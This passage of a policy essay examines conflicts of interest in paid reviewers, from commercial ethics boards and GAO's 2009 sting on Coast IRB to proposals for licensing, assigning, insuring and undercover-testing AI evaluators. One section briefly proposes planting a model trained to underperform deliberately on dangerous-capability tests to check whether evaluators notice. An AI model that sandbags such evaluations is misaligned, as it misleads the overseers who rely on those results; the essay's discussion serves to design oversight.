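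The model also covers only one client at a time. Western's average client supplied so little of its work that losing one would hardly have mattered. Redwood Research, which took part in the Hugging Face investigation, describes itself as secure for another reason. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood wrote on the forum LessWrong that losing official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat." If he is right, *V* is low for Redwood. An evaluator whose whole programme depends on access to unreleased models has more to lose.

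Owners may have a shorter time horizon than their staff. An investor who plans to sell the firm in three years will give full weight to the fees from a satisfied client but may have left before any scandal. In a news release about research on commercial ethics boards, Penn Medicine similarly said that private-equity owners' desire for quick returns can make it even harder to keep the focus on ethics.

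### The objection applied to AI evaluators

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this argument for AI. The essay, published by AI Frontiers and republished by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, accepts much of the case for private expertise but objects that developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them under the licensing schemes. Connecticut's pilot, for example, allows the state to approve up to five IVOs, which is enough for a developer turned down by one to try another.

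The essay counts California's SB 813 as a failure, although it became law in September. On the same day, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which will bar unregistered people from conducting covered AI audits from 2029. Registration gives auditors something more to lose, but by itself it doesn't limit a client's freedom to leave an auditor.

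An evaluator can lose more than its fees. In November, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside AI companies much as resident inspectors work at nuclear plants. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replied that many of the group's members have close ties to the AI industry through their funders and staff. The comparison with nuclear inspectors also falls short because the US government employs them, which means a plant can't decline to invite a strict one back.

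*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the Forum's own standard for independence. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who, halfway through an assessment, receives a job offer from the developer at four times his salary. The evaluator worries that he would lose both the job and any future evaluations if he wrote a lukewarm report. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's employment check misses pending job offers, recent employment and past consulting, and nothing in the standard stops developers from using future access as leverage.

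His posts describe sources of pressure but do not show that any particular evaluation was too lenient. The job offer is still a useful addition to the model, because the person writing the report has a private *V*, which may be large even if the organisation takes no fee and has a dozen other clients. A ban on accepting work from a developer for some time after evaluating it would address this more directly than a rule about payment.

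Independence also isn't enough if the evaluator answers the wrong question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Turned round, these warnings give three conditions for sound assessment:

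- it examines the mechanisms most likely to cause serious harm
- it covers the harms that people actually suffer
- it serves the public more than it shields the company

The Center's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A randomly chosen, publicly funded auditor would have had the same problem, because the fault lay in what the law required auditors to examine. The third condition is relevant to legal protection for certified developers. If a certificate helps a company in court, a weak assessment may leave victims worse off than no assessment.

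*Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US government agency NTIA, had already called disclosure of an audit's scope and methods critical, especially where no common standard exists. It also records a suggestion that AI audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors may be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance. Liability raises *L*, which helps, but it may also push auditors towards narrow questions that are safe to answer.

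### Assigned and publicly funded evaluators

Lemmens and Elliott's preferred remedy already existed in parts of Europe. In 1999, Swiss authorities learned that a research firm in Basel was recruiting asylum seekers and people from Eastern Europe for drug trials, and that some of them received consent forms in languages they didn't understand. The principal investigator ran the firm and also directed the local branch of the commercial ethics board that approved the work. Basel then required ethics boards to register and obtain official approval, and it approved no commercial ones. It gave the approved boards exclusive jurisdiction, so a sponsor couldn't seek approval from a different board. The Swiss Supreme Court upheld the rules because it considered ethics review a public function with a mandate from the state.

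France and Denmark also had ethics committees with exclusive territories by the early 1990s. Emanuel, who favoured regional bodies, agreed that protecting research subjects "merits a truly independent regulatory structure." The two sides disagreed sharply about whether commercial boards were worse than hospital boards, but much less about what should replace both. The question is still open in Canada, where Healthy Debate's *Is industry shaping Canada's research ethics ecosystem?* (2026) urged the government to keep ethics oversight independent as it modernises clinical trials.

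Territories would make little sense for a handful of AI developers whose models are used worldwide. A public body could instead assign a licensed evaluator to each model, either at random or according to expertise. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists two proposals that are more centralised: a single independent or semi-independent testing organisation, and a government body that approves systems before release. Under either proposal, a developer would have no competing evaluators to choose from.

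In the model, who chooses the evaluator appears to matter more than who pays. If a public body assigns the evaluator and the developer pays a fixed fee, the developer can't reward or punish the evaluator with future work, so *r* is zero. If a public fund pays but the developer chooses, the evaluator still needs the developer to pick it next time, so it faces the same pressure as before. Pooled funding is therefore a weak remedy unless it comes with assignment, though it may reassure the public and help small evaluators survive.

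The best-known trial, an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their work. Public institutes that test AI models without charging developers are another precedent, but they too may need developers' goodwill to see unreleased systems. Assigning evaluators, like licensing them, would work best if they had a legal right of access.

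Assignment also has drawbacks. A developer often knows which evaluators are competent, and a lottery ignores that knowledge. An evaluator with guaranteed work has less reason to be quick or to improve its tests, and it faces no penalty for false alarms. These objections are serious in a field with few experts. A public body could reduce them by matching evaluators to the type of test and dropping those whose work proves poor, if it can tell good work from bad.

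### Insurance in place of certification

The AI Frontiers essay instead proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer would assess a developer's models and practices, set a premium and perhaps attach conditions, such as stronger security. If the developer became liable for a covered harm, the insurer would pay. The essay argues that the insurer therefore stakes its own capital on its assessment of the risk.

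Suppose a developer needs $1 billion of insurance and faces a 2 percent chance each year of a claim for the full amount, so the expected loss is $20 million a year. An insurer that wrongly puts the chance at 1 percent and charges $10 million a year will lose $10 million a year on average. An evaluator that makes the same mistake loses nothing unless someone exposes it. Insurance therefore reduces the need for a regulator to catch lenient verdicts, because a lenient insurer loses money when the harm occurs.

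Insurance also offers a way around a dilemma that Shlegeris describes. If a developer refuses access, an assessor can give it a bad score, which looks unfair to anyone who knows the company is safer than that, or make its best guess, which rewards companies for hiding bad news. An insurer can let the developer keep its secrets and charge a higher premium for what it can't see.

A post for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives another reason to expect insurers to behave well. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, but its owner has no reason to count that benefit. An insurer that covers most of the street does count it, and may pay for precautions that no single owner would. By the same logic, a firm insuring several AI developers could profit from safety research that helps all of them. The post's author works for an AI insurance firm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*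 (Trout, 2025) gives a contact address at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so Trout appears to work for one too, but states that the company did not fund the research. Like evaluators who favour compulsory evaluation, people who sell AI insurance would gain from a law requiring it.

### Would insurers price a rare catastrophe?

Insurers are already wary of ordinary AI losses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* relays a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought official permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, attributed this to a perception that AI is too much of a "black box."

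*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the problem to missing information. Insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. They therefore can't price moral hazard (people taking less care because they have insurance) or adverse selection (the riskiest customers being the keenest to buy). Making cover compulsory would ease adverse selection, since safe developers would have to buy it too, but insurers still wouldn't know which developers are careless.

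Insurance against cyberattacks is a discouraging precedent. According to CSIS, that market took about twenty years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security, so insurers learned to price risk but did little to reduce it. According to another post for LawAI, part of the difficulty was that most organisations kept attacks secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, and early policies mostly covered data breaches because state laws required firms to report those. The threats also kept changing. An AI insurance law would need to require incident reporting from the start, and insurers would still need skilled evaluators to inspect the models. The advantage is that the insurer would hire the evaluators and would want them to report any problems they found.

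Insurance handles catastrophes less well than ordinary losses. If an AI disaster that does $100 billion of damage has a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $200 million a year. An insurer with $5 billion of capital can't lose more than $5 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. Even a perfectly informed insurer therefore has a financial reason to care about only one-twentieth of the expected harm. It would also have about a 98 percent chance of going ten years without the disaster, so a reckless underwriter could build a good record and retire before it happened.

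Premiums can also fall short for a legal reason. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that under broadly applicable American law, developers are liable only if they skipped well-established precautions that a plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm. An insurer bases premiums on what courts will make its client pay, which could be very little for a new kind of AI accident. Lemmens and Elliott's doubts about lawsuits also apply here, since premiums will be low if most claims settle quietly for modest sums.

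Supporters have answers to both problems, but each takes the scheme further from ordinary private insurance. Trout (2024) proposed making developers strictly liable for these risks, even without proof of carelessness, with the government providing the insurance. Developers training models above a set amount of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run, ideally in line with the computing power used. This avoids the capital limit but brings back the problem of a public body judging risk. Computing power is also a crude guide to danger, since a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a run of the same size.

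Catastrophe bonds would cover extreme AI risk with private money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes bonds whose investors would take on a developer's extreme risk in exchange for a high yield. Investors would put up the money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster occurred, so a claim couldn't bankrupt the fund. They would still need to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and the bond would pay out no more than they had put up.

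### Would developers shop for insurers?

Developers would shop around for insurers unless the law gave them no choice. Suppose five honest insurers estimate the same $20 million risk with some error and quote $12 million, $16 million, $20 million, $24 million and $28 million. The developer will take the $12 million quote, which is 40 percent too low even though the average of the five is right. As with ethics boards, shopping can succeed even if nobody lowers their standards.

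An insurer that won a developer's contract by underestimating the risk would lose money, which is a real advantage over certification. Overly optimistic insurers soon learn or go out of business when claims are frequent, but they may do neither when the risk is a 1-in-500 disaster. Developers could also look for insurers with easy conditions or very little capital, since an insurer that would go bankrupt in a disaster anyway can offer a low price. Minimum capital rules and a public check on the insurer's risk model would limit this, though the regulator would need its own expertise.

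A mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers, could end evaluator shopping if every developer had to join the same one. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, want frontier developers to form a mutual that enforces standards, reviews incidents and pools safety research. They doubt that courts can do this, since most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than an expert investigation of what went wrong. Members of a mutual would help pay for each other's accidents, which gives rivals with relevant expertise a reason to inspect one another.

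A mutual's members would also own the body that judges them. They would want strict rules for whichever company seemed most reckless, but they might all prefer lenient rules where compliance is expensive, especially if the harm would fall on outsiders and exceed the mutual's funds. A mutual could therefore stop one developer from escaping its peers' scrutiny and still hold all of them to standards that are too low.

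## Do paid ethics boards approve studies they should refuse?

Both sides of the debate over commercial ethics boards relied heavily on anecdotes, because outsiders rarely know what the right decision on a study would have been. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) avoided this problem by inventing a study that no careful board should have approved. Between January 2008 and March 2009, its investigators also invented an ethics board and a medical device company to see how real firms and officials would respond. In *Human Subjects Research*, Kutz (2009) told a House subcommittee that the system was open to "unethical manipulation".

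The subcommittee asked for the test after learning that Copernicus, another commercial board, had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud. The hearing transcript, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2012), includes details missing from GAO's written testimony, and some of them change what the test can show.

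### An invented board and an invented company

GAO's fake ethics board, Maryland Hause, had a website, a mailbox and a three-legged dog named Trooper as its president. Its advertisements promised "Fast Approval!" and described the board as "HHS approved", referring to the federal health department. Five real companies asked about its services. A sixth sent documents because it wanted to add one of its clinics to a trial involving invasive surgery. A research coordinator later said the low price and quick turnaround had attracted the company.

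GAO turned the work down, claiming financial trouble, and destroyed the documents. But the trial was privately funded and didn't involve any FDA-regulated product, so the fake board could have approved the new clinic without registering with any federal agency.

The investigators registered the fake board with the health department anyway, using an online form. They then applied for a "federalwide assurance" for their fake device company. An organisation must give this promise to follow the rules on human subjects before it can receive federal money for research involving them. The department approved the application, which named the fake board as the company's reviewer. The names GAO used across its fake entities included April Phuls, Timothy Wittless and the town of Chetesville, Arizona.

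The law required the department to consider whether a board named in an application was adequate, but the three employees who handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month did not check whether the information was true. Jerry Menikoff, who ran the federal Office for Human Research Protections, compared the register to a "contact phone book". He said the department's inspector general had asked for a simple list in 1998, after more laborious checks had done little for research subjects. He also pointed out that GAO had not obtained federal money, which would have required much closer scrutiny. GAO hadn't applied for any, and Kutz said a fake application might have displaced a real one.

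Menikoff had a point, since a list of addresses can be useful even if nobody vets it, but other people took this list as a sign of approval. One of the boards that later refused GAO's fake study said the assurance number on the company's website had made the company more credible.

This is the investigation's firmest result. The small sample matters less here because every applicant went through the same procedure, which did not include checking the facts. California's planned register of AI auditors could mislead people in the same way if the state lists applicants without verifying what they say about themselves.

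### A litre of gel

The fake device company then approached three commercial boards about Adhesiabloc, a gel meant to reduce adhesions, the bands of scar tissue that can form after abdominal surgery. GAO copied the format of a real protocol it found online and made up the gel's ingredients. According to Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's chairman, the real protocol was for a high-risk product that the FDA had withdrawn after deaths and infections.

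Under the plan, an assistant would put a litre of the gel into a woman's abdomen after surgery and leave it there. The surgeon had to be out of the room, so a patient who later fell ill would return to a doctor who knew nothing about the gel. A second operation about 20 weeks later would show whether the gel had worked.

The protocol named an active ingredient that made up 2.5 percent of the product but did not identify the rest. It mentioned animal tests but omitted their results, as well as where the operations would take place, who would perform them and who would pay for the second one. The gel matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices. The lead researcher was fictitious, and his forged Virginia medical licence dated from 1990, although doctors there must renew their licences every two years.

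GAO told all three boards in its first emails that it was shopping for a board. Two of them objected to the study so thoroughly that GAO gave up:

- **Fox** asked for the results of the animal tests. Its staff called the protocol "awful" and a "piece of junk", and its manager worried that the gel could cause infection or sepsis. She thought the submission too poor to send to the board's members.
- **Argus** asked where and when the procedures would take place, and wanted the diagram on which the researcher would record his incisions. Its members voted unanimously to reject the study. One of them, who said he had 15 years' experience there, called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

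The third board, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, asked for a consent form readable at a fifth-grade level. GAO's investigators rewrote the form with medical information from the internet, and Coast's board approved the study by seven votes to none. In its minutes, the board described the gel as "probably very safe" and wrote that "risk assessment is not required." Coast gave its first approval on 30 October 2008 and its final approval a week later.

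None of the three boards questioned the researcher's CV or medical licence. Fox and Argus refused the study because they read the protocol and saw that it was dangerous, even though they had not noticed that the company was fake.

### What Coast failed to check

Coast skipped the risk assessment because GAO had told it, falsely, that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. A search of the FDA's online database would have shown no clearance. One of Coast's doctors asked whether the claim was accurate, but nobody followed up. He told his colleagues by email that a lack of FDA approval would not affect his recommendation. The board's chair relied on that recommendation and voted for the study without reading the full protocol.

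Once Coast looked into the company, it quickly found the fraud. Coast announced in a press release, *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* (2009), that "a routine audit" had exposed the forged licence, a clearance number that did not exist and a trial site that was really a strip mall. But Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, said under oath that the checks began after a letter from the subcommittee arrived on 23 February 2009, and that most of the work took a team three or four hours.

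The FDA had already sent Coast a *Warning Letter* (2008) after a July 2007 inspection prompted by a complaint. Joanne Less, an FDA official, testified that Coast's previous chief executive had inserted himself into the review process and misused expedited review, the quick route for low-risk matters. He had assigned one such review to someone with only a high school education. This is more direct evidence of business interference than the Adhesiabloc vote, because a manager had meddled in a particular review.

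Coast's marketing also suggested that it thought clients wanted an easy review. It sent GAO's company a coupon for a free review, worth $1,300, with the slogan "Coast through your next study". Dueber replied that the coupon predated him and that the board's members were independent contractors who knew nothing about the company's income. Defenders of other commercial boards had described similar separations in 2006, but at Coast the separation did not ensure that anyone read the protocol properly.

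### The hearing and Coast's closure

At the hearing on 26 March 2009, Dueber accused GAO of defrauding an innocent company. He argued that only the executive branch could run a sting, and only when it had probable cause to suspect a crime. Coast's lawyer also claimed that the sting breached the separation of powers, according to Medical Device Daily (2009). Dueber said that Coast had spent more than $100,000 defending itself and would have to lay off at least five people. He asked why GAO had picked only three boards when it could have tested 40 or 50.

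His defence of the decision was weaker. He presented a toxicology report, completed the day before, which found no sound scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. Stupak asked how any expert could know this when GAO had never said what most of the product was made of. The report also came five months after the approval, so even if it was convincing, it could not excuse the decision.

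The FDA had a better objection to the claim by GAO's Kutz that a real company could have used Coast's approval to begin testing on people. Less explained that a study of a significant-risk device also needs the FDA's permission, so starting without it would have been illegal. But she conceded that the agency would not necessarily know if a sponsor failed to come forward. The FDA was therefore relying on a company that had already lied to Coast to tell the agency about its study.

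Four days after the hearing, Coast promised twelve reforms, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Heeds Call of Congress and Pledges Comprehensive Reforms* (2009). The FDA sent another warning letter on 14 April, and its *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) lists five failures. Coast had not established that the study minimized risks or that the expected benefits justified them. It had not made the required decision about how risky the device was, and it had approved a consent form that lacked basic elements. It also had not shown that it could judge research against the law and professional standards.

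Coast agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or allow new subjects into existing ones. It was overseeing about 300 active studies by some 3,000 investigators. The FDA called its action precautionary and said it had no specific knowledge that any other study Coast had reviewed lacked adequate protections.

By the end of April, Coast had decided to close. It told its staff that "several key customers have already pulled their studies" (PharmaTimes, *Beleaguered Coast IRB calls it a day as clients jump ship*, 2009). Chesapeake Research Review, another commercial board, took over oversight of Coast's ongoing studies (Pharmafile, *Coast first casualty in US overhaul of IRB system*, 2009).

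Coast, which Stupak said had grossed $9.3 million the year before, lost its whole business over one bad decision, and defenders of the market can take some comfort from that. But its customers left after a congressional hearing and an FDA order that had made Coast almost useless to anyone with a new study. The 2008 warning letter was also public, yet Coast still had hundreds of studies a year later. It took an elaborate government operation to produce the exposure that ruined the board.

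### One approval out of three

Three boards are too few to estimate how common bad decisions were. Even if GAO had picked them at random, one approval out of three would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 91 percent for the share of commercial boards that would approve the study. GAO instead chose boards whose initial paperwork looked less burdensome, which probably made a lax one easier to find. Kutz told the subcommittee he could not say whether the results were isolated cases or "the tip of the iceberg".

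The boards also may not have received the same information. Kutz testified that GAO had given the false FDA clearance to "the one IRB", which seems to mean that Fox and Argus did not receive it. If so, only Coast had that reason to trust the gel. But Coast's doctor said in his email that he would have recommended approval even without the clearance, which weakens this excuse.

The decision is even harder to blame on payment. All three boards depended on client fees, yet two refused a prospective client. Fox and Argus charged GAO for their reviews, but Coast, the only board to approve the study, never did. Coast may still have had a financial motive, because its free review was a bid for future business. GAO did not vary who chose or paid the boards, so its test cannot separate the effect of payment from that of carelessness.

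Commercial pressure could also have weakened reviews by making them faster. Dueber had told the subcommittee's staff that Coast's members tried to decide within 24 to 48 hours of receiving a protocol. When a member of Congress asked whether the emphasis on speed had contributed to the failure, Kutz said it probably had. A board that sells fast reviews may approve a bad study because its members don't have time to read it, even if they aren't afraid of losing the client. Paying the board from a public fund would do little about this if the board still competed on turnaround time.

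GAO did not test a hospital board, and one might not always have done better. Dueber said that the doctor who led Coast's review was a gynaecologist who also chaired the ethics board of a California hospital. He might have made the same mistake there, although colleagues with more time might have corrected him.

A dishonest sponsor, however, needs only one approval. GAO's fake company approached three boards and one approved its study. Kutz believed a real company could have ignored the two refusals.

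### Other evidence on the quality of decisions

Edward Markey, a member of the subcommittee, said Coast's own records showed that it had approved all 356 protocols it reviewed over five years. Of 2,492 individual votes, only one was against. Dueber disputed the figures. He thought they might come from Coast's internal audits, and said some audits had overturned earlier approvals.

A perfect approval rate would be weaker evidence of lax review than it seems, because ethics boards usually ask for changes before a final vote, and a sponsor that can't satisfy them may withdraw. Fox's refusal of Adhesiabloc would not have appeared in a count of board votes, because the protocol never reached the board. The lack of dissent is more worrying, because seven people who had each read hundreds of protocols closely would probably have disagreed more than once, unless they had settled their differences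 before voting.

*Trial safety lacking, says GAO* (Katsnelson) quotes the medical director of Aspire, a rival board, who rejected the idea that Coast was typical. Paul Goebel, a former FDA official, described a few careful independent boards and others that reviewed studies quickly and took applicants at their word. This fits GAO's results, but both men had an interest in distinguishing careful boards from the others. Goebel had been a vice president of Chesapeake, the board that later took over Coast's studies.

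The evidence on hospital boards is no more reassuring. Kutz cites a 1996 GAO report that found some ethics boards spent only one or two minutes on each review. Most boards at the time probably belonged to universities and hospitals. The deaths at academic centres that Emanuel listed in 2006 also occurred in studies such boards had approved. None of this evidence gives a rate of bad decisions to compare with the rate at commercial boards.

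Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison, which would send the same mix of sound and flawed protocols to both kinds of board, and GAO does not appear to have repeated its undercover test. In 2023 GAO was still urging federal agencies to look for the validated measure of quality that Emanuel had found lacking. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at Columbia University, tried to study how ethics boards work, but the large commercial boards declined to take part. They may have had ordinary business reasons for keeping their deliberations private, but their refusal means researchers know least about the boards that review a large share of American drug trials.

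### An undercover test for AI evaluators

GAO's method would need some changes to work on AI evaluators. Its investigators hid their identities by using email and fax, and there were so many small device companies that an unfamiliar one attracted no suspicion. An AI evaluator knows every frontier developer by name and may work in a developer's offices. A public body would therefore need a real developer's help to run the test, and would have to make sure the developer did not warn the evaluator.

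The simplest submission would be a safety report with deliberate flaws. For example, the report could conclude that a model can't help with cyberattacks from tests that gave it too little time to succeed. It could also describe a safeguard that the company's records show was never switched on, or cite an experiment without supplying the results, as GAO did with its animal tests. It would be harder to submit a model that the developer had trained to have a known fault, such as deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous skills.

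The test should also include sound reports and safe models. GAO sent out only a bad study, so a board that rejected everything would have passed. An evaluator that flags safe models as dangerous is not much more useful than one that misses real dangers.

Evaluators often don't give a simple yes or no, so the test would have to measure more than the final verdict:

- whether the evaluator found the flaw
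- whether it asked for the missing evidence or checked the developer's claims against records
- whether the flaw appeared in the main conclusions, in an appendix or nowhere
- whether the wording became milder after the developer commented on a draft

Comparing an evaluator's working notes with its final report would help to separate incompetence from leniency. An evaluator that never noticed a problem needs better staff or more time, while one that recorded the problem but left it out of the report may have been protecting its relationship with the client. At Coast, the email from the doctor who questioned the FDA clearance and then dismissed the issue provided this kind of evidence.

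To learn whether payment matters, the testers would have to vary it. They could tell a random half of the evaluators that the developer had selected them and might hire them again, and tell the rest that a public body had assigned them and that the developer had no say in their future work. If both groups received the same material and the first group missed or softened more flaws, the developer's power to choose its evaluators would be the likely cause.

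Such an experiment would need many more evaluations than the field can supply. Suppose assigned evaluators pass a flawed report 20 percent of the time and client-chosen ones pass it 40 percent of the time. The testers would need about 80 evaluations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this large difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Planting several flaws in each report would reduce that number somewhat, but not in proportion to the number of flaws, because an evaluator who misses one flaw is more likely to miss another.

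Undercover tests could help with enforcement long before they settled the question about payment. In the earlier example of the $10 million client, honesty became the cheaper choice once the chance of exposure reached about 8.3 percent. If the evaluator couldn't tell fake assignments from real ones, a regulator could create that chance by making one assignment in twelve a fake. For a firm that does six assessments a year, that means one fake every two years. This would still be expensive, since each fake could occupy scarce experts for weeks, so the cheapest place to start would be shorter tests of written safety reports.

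A new system could easily avoid Dueber's complaint about the legality of the GAO operation. A licensing law could authorise undercover tests and require evaluators, as a condition of their licence, to consent to them without knowing when they will happen. The law should also set the consequences of failing. A single missed flaw might call for retraining and another test, while proof that an evaluator had concealed a serious danger would justify revoking its licence.

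## Do clients shop for lenient reviewers?

GAO's fictitious company got its approval by applying to three review boards and ignoring the two that refused. Real sponsors have also sometimes switched boards after an unfavorable review, but nobody knows how often. The FDA considered a rule that would have revealed such cases, but dropped it in 2006, partly because it had heard of so few.

Sponsors compare boards for several reasons, many of them innocent. They may want a faster or cheaper review, or they may submit a study to several boards at once so that clinics can open sooner. Evidence that sponsors care about speed therefore doesn't show that they want leniency. Critics worry about sponsors who take a study that one board has refused or criticised to another board that doesn't know about the earlier review.

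### What the inspector general heard in 1998

The health department's inspector general raised the problem in two reports in June 1998, warning in the one on independent boards that a sponsor could respond to criticism by hiring another board without telling it about the earlier review. Sponsors had considerable freedom to do this when a study had no federal funding, which was true of nearly all the proposals independent boards reviewed. Some of the boards' representatives favoured a federal rule requiring sponsors to disclose earlier reviews. They may have had a commercial reason too, since the rule would have made it harder for clients to leave a strict board quietly.

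The companion report, *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform* (1998), recommended such a rule. The inspector general's staff had "heard of a few situations" in which dissatisfied sponsors or researchers switched to a board that did not know the first had been involved. The evidence was second-hand, and the report did not estimate how common the practice was.

There was much better evidence that sponsors wanted speed. The independent boards said they took about 11 days on average to decide on a new study, compared with about 37 days at the academic centres the inspector general's staff visited. At those rates, a sponsor could go to three independent boards one after another in less time than one academic review took.

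### The rule the FDA considered

In March 2002, the FDA asked the public whether sponsors and researchers should have to tell a board about earlier reviews of the same study. The agency stressed that the inspector general had never objected to seeking a second opinion. The first board might have been wrong, but the danger was that the second would not hear about a real problem, such as a risk that an expert on the first board had recognised from animal studies.

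The eight sets of questions in the FDA's notice show how hard the rule would have been to write. The FDA asked whether a researcher who knows that a board has rejected someone else using the same protocol should have to tell his own board, and whether the answer changes if his board has already approved the study. It also asked whether a request for major changes should count as an unfavourable review, and whether sponsors should disclose approvals too. Boards did not generally have to record their reasons for approving a study, so the next board would have learned little from a list of past approvals.

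The FDA saw a risk that disclosure could make reviews worse, because a board might copy a well-known institution's verdict even if that verdict was poorly founded. Disclosure would also be hard to enforce. The inspector general wanted sponsors to tell boards about earlier reviews, but not the FDA, and if the agency didn't know about a review, it would struggle to notice that a sponsor had failed to mention it.

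### Fifty-five comments

*Under scrutiny*, a trade article about the responses, reports that some people thought shopping was common and others saw no evidence for a rule. Robert Nelson, who chaired the ethics board at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, wrote that the problem "is significant and may be widespread." His board had recently rejected two protocols, citing safety and the use of an invasive measurement in young children. The sponsor of one did not respond to the board's concerns. The other study was under way at other institutions, and Nelson had no assurance that their boards knew about the objections.

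Nelson's second example is more specific than anything in the inspector general's reports, but it may not have been shopping. Sponsors of large trials often apply to many hospitals' boards at the same time, so the other boards may have approved the study before Philadelphia's board rejected it. Disclosing the rejection could still have helped the children at the other hospitals.

Two executives at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline replied that there was no substantive evidence that existing safeguards were inadequate. Stacey Berg, who chaired the boards at Baylor College of Medicine, argued that every board has to review a protocol fully, so it gains nothing from learning that another board approved it. This is a good argument against disclosing approvals, but it is less convincing against disclosing refusals, because even a thorough board can miss something that another board noticed.

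The American Society of Gene Therapy worried that if a board approved a study that another had refused and a subject was harmed, lawyers could use the earlier refusal in a lawsuit against the approving board. That risk might make boards too cautious, but it would also give them a reason to take the earlier objections seriously.

Phillips (2002), writing for an association of more than 145 research universities, said that a few anecdotes could not justify a regulation and that the FDA's questions would probably just produce more anecdotes. She suggested that the agency commission a proper study. That was sensible, but the FDA's January 2006 withdrawal notice mentions no such study. According to the notice, most of the 55 comments came from people who reported little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping and did not consider it a significant problem. Many commenters warned of extra work and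 delays, especially for trials with many sites. The federal Office for Human Research Protections also had no reason to think that shopping occurred regularly in research funded by the health department. The FDA concluded that shopping "either does not occur or does not present a problem" serious enough to justify a rule.

### Why nobody could count the cases

The FDA put too much weight on the lack of first-hand reports. A board that refuses a study usually doesn't know where the sponsor goes next, and a board that later approves it may not know about the refusal. The sponsor knows about both decisions but has little reason to tell a regulator. Most people who answered the FDA could therefore have said truthfully that they had never seen shopping, even if it was common.

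Another limitation is that the health department's office oversaw federally funded research, whereas the inspector general had been most concerned about privately funded studies. The office's view was reasonable for its own field but provided little evidence about commercial boards.

Counting cases of reviewer shopping would require a record of every submission and its outcome, and a way to recognise a study resubmitted under a new title. The record would also have to include studies that never reached a vote, such as the one GAO approached Fox about.

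At the 2009 hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, a congressman asked whether any agency would notice that only one of three boards had accepted a study. Joanne Less of the FDA pointed to a rule for medical devices. If a sponsor calls a device low-risk and a board disagrees, the sponsor has five days to tell the FDA, so this rule also relies on the sponsor to report the disagreement.

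In defending the decision to drop the disclosure rule, Less said that companies had legitimate reasons to use several boards, and that a trial with 40 sites could overwhelm those boards with one another's reviews. A board would also find it hard to judge another's verdict without knowing how that board worked. These problems are real, but the FDA could have reduced them by requiring disclosure only of refusals and of studies that sponsors withdrew after criticism.

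Coast, the board that approved GAO's fake study, had offered a free-review coupon whose small print invited clients to try Coast and another board at the same time. The coupon wrongly claimed that the FDA had removed a ban on shopping, when the agency had only decided not to require disclosure. Coast also promised to destroy its records of the study if the client chose the other board. Its chief executive told the committee that he had stopped using the coupon. He also called for a database where boards could look up earlier submissions.

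The coupon is evidence that a board expected clients to compare reviewers, but not that any client used it to get around a refusal. Apart from GAO's staged example, most of the public evidence against sponsors comes from the inspector general's "few situations" and complaints like Nelson's. It is reasonable to believe some shopping took place, but there is no basis for calling it common or rare.

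### How repeated tries add up

The earlier example of a sponsor with five boards to try follows a general formula. If each of *n* independent reviewers wrongly passes a bad case with probability *p*, all of them refuse with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one approves with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one third and the client tries three reviewers, the chance that all three refuse is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent, so the client has about a 70 percent chance of approval. The table shows the result for other values.

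| Chance that one reviewer wrongly passes the case | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 14 percent | 23 percent | 40 percent |
| 20 percent | 49 percent | 67 percent | 89 percent |
| 33 percent | 70 percent | 87 percent | 98 percent |

The one-third figure matches GAO's test, but it is only an illustration. The test was so small that its results are consistent with a chance of approval after three tries anywhere from a few percent to near certainty.

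Shopping is less likely to succeed because reviewers tend to agree with one another. Suppose that half of all bad studies are so plainly dangerous that no board would pass them, and that each board has a two-in-three chance of passing any of the others. Boards still pass a third of bad studies on average, but a sponsor with a randomly chosen bad study now has only a 48 percent chance of approval after three tries. If all boards reached the same verdict on every study, further tries wouldn't help.

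But a sponsor can learn from each refusal. It might reword an alarming passage or leave out a detail that the previous board disliked, without making the study safer. If this raised the chance of approval from one third at the first board to one half at the second and two thirds at the third, the sponsor would have an 89 percent chance of approval from at least one of them.

### What bond ratings add

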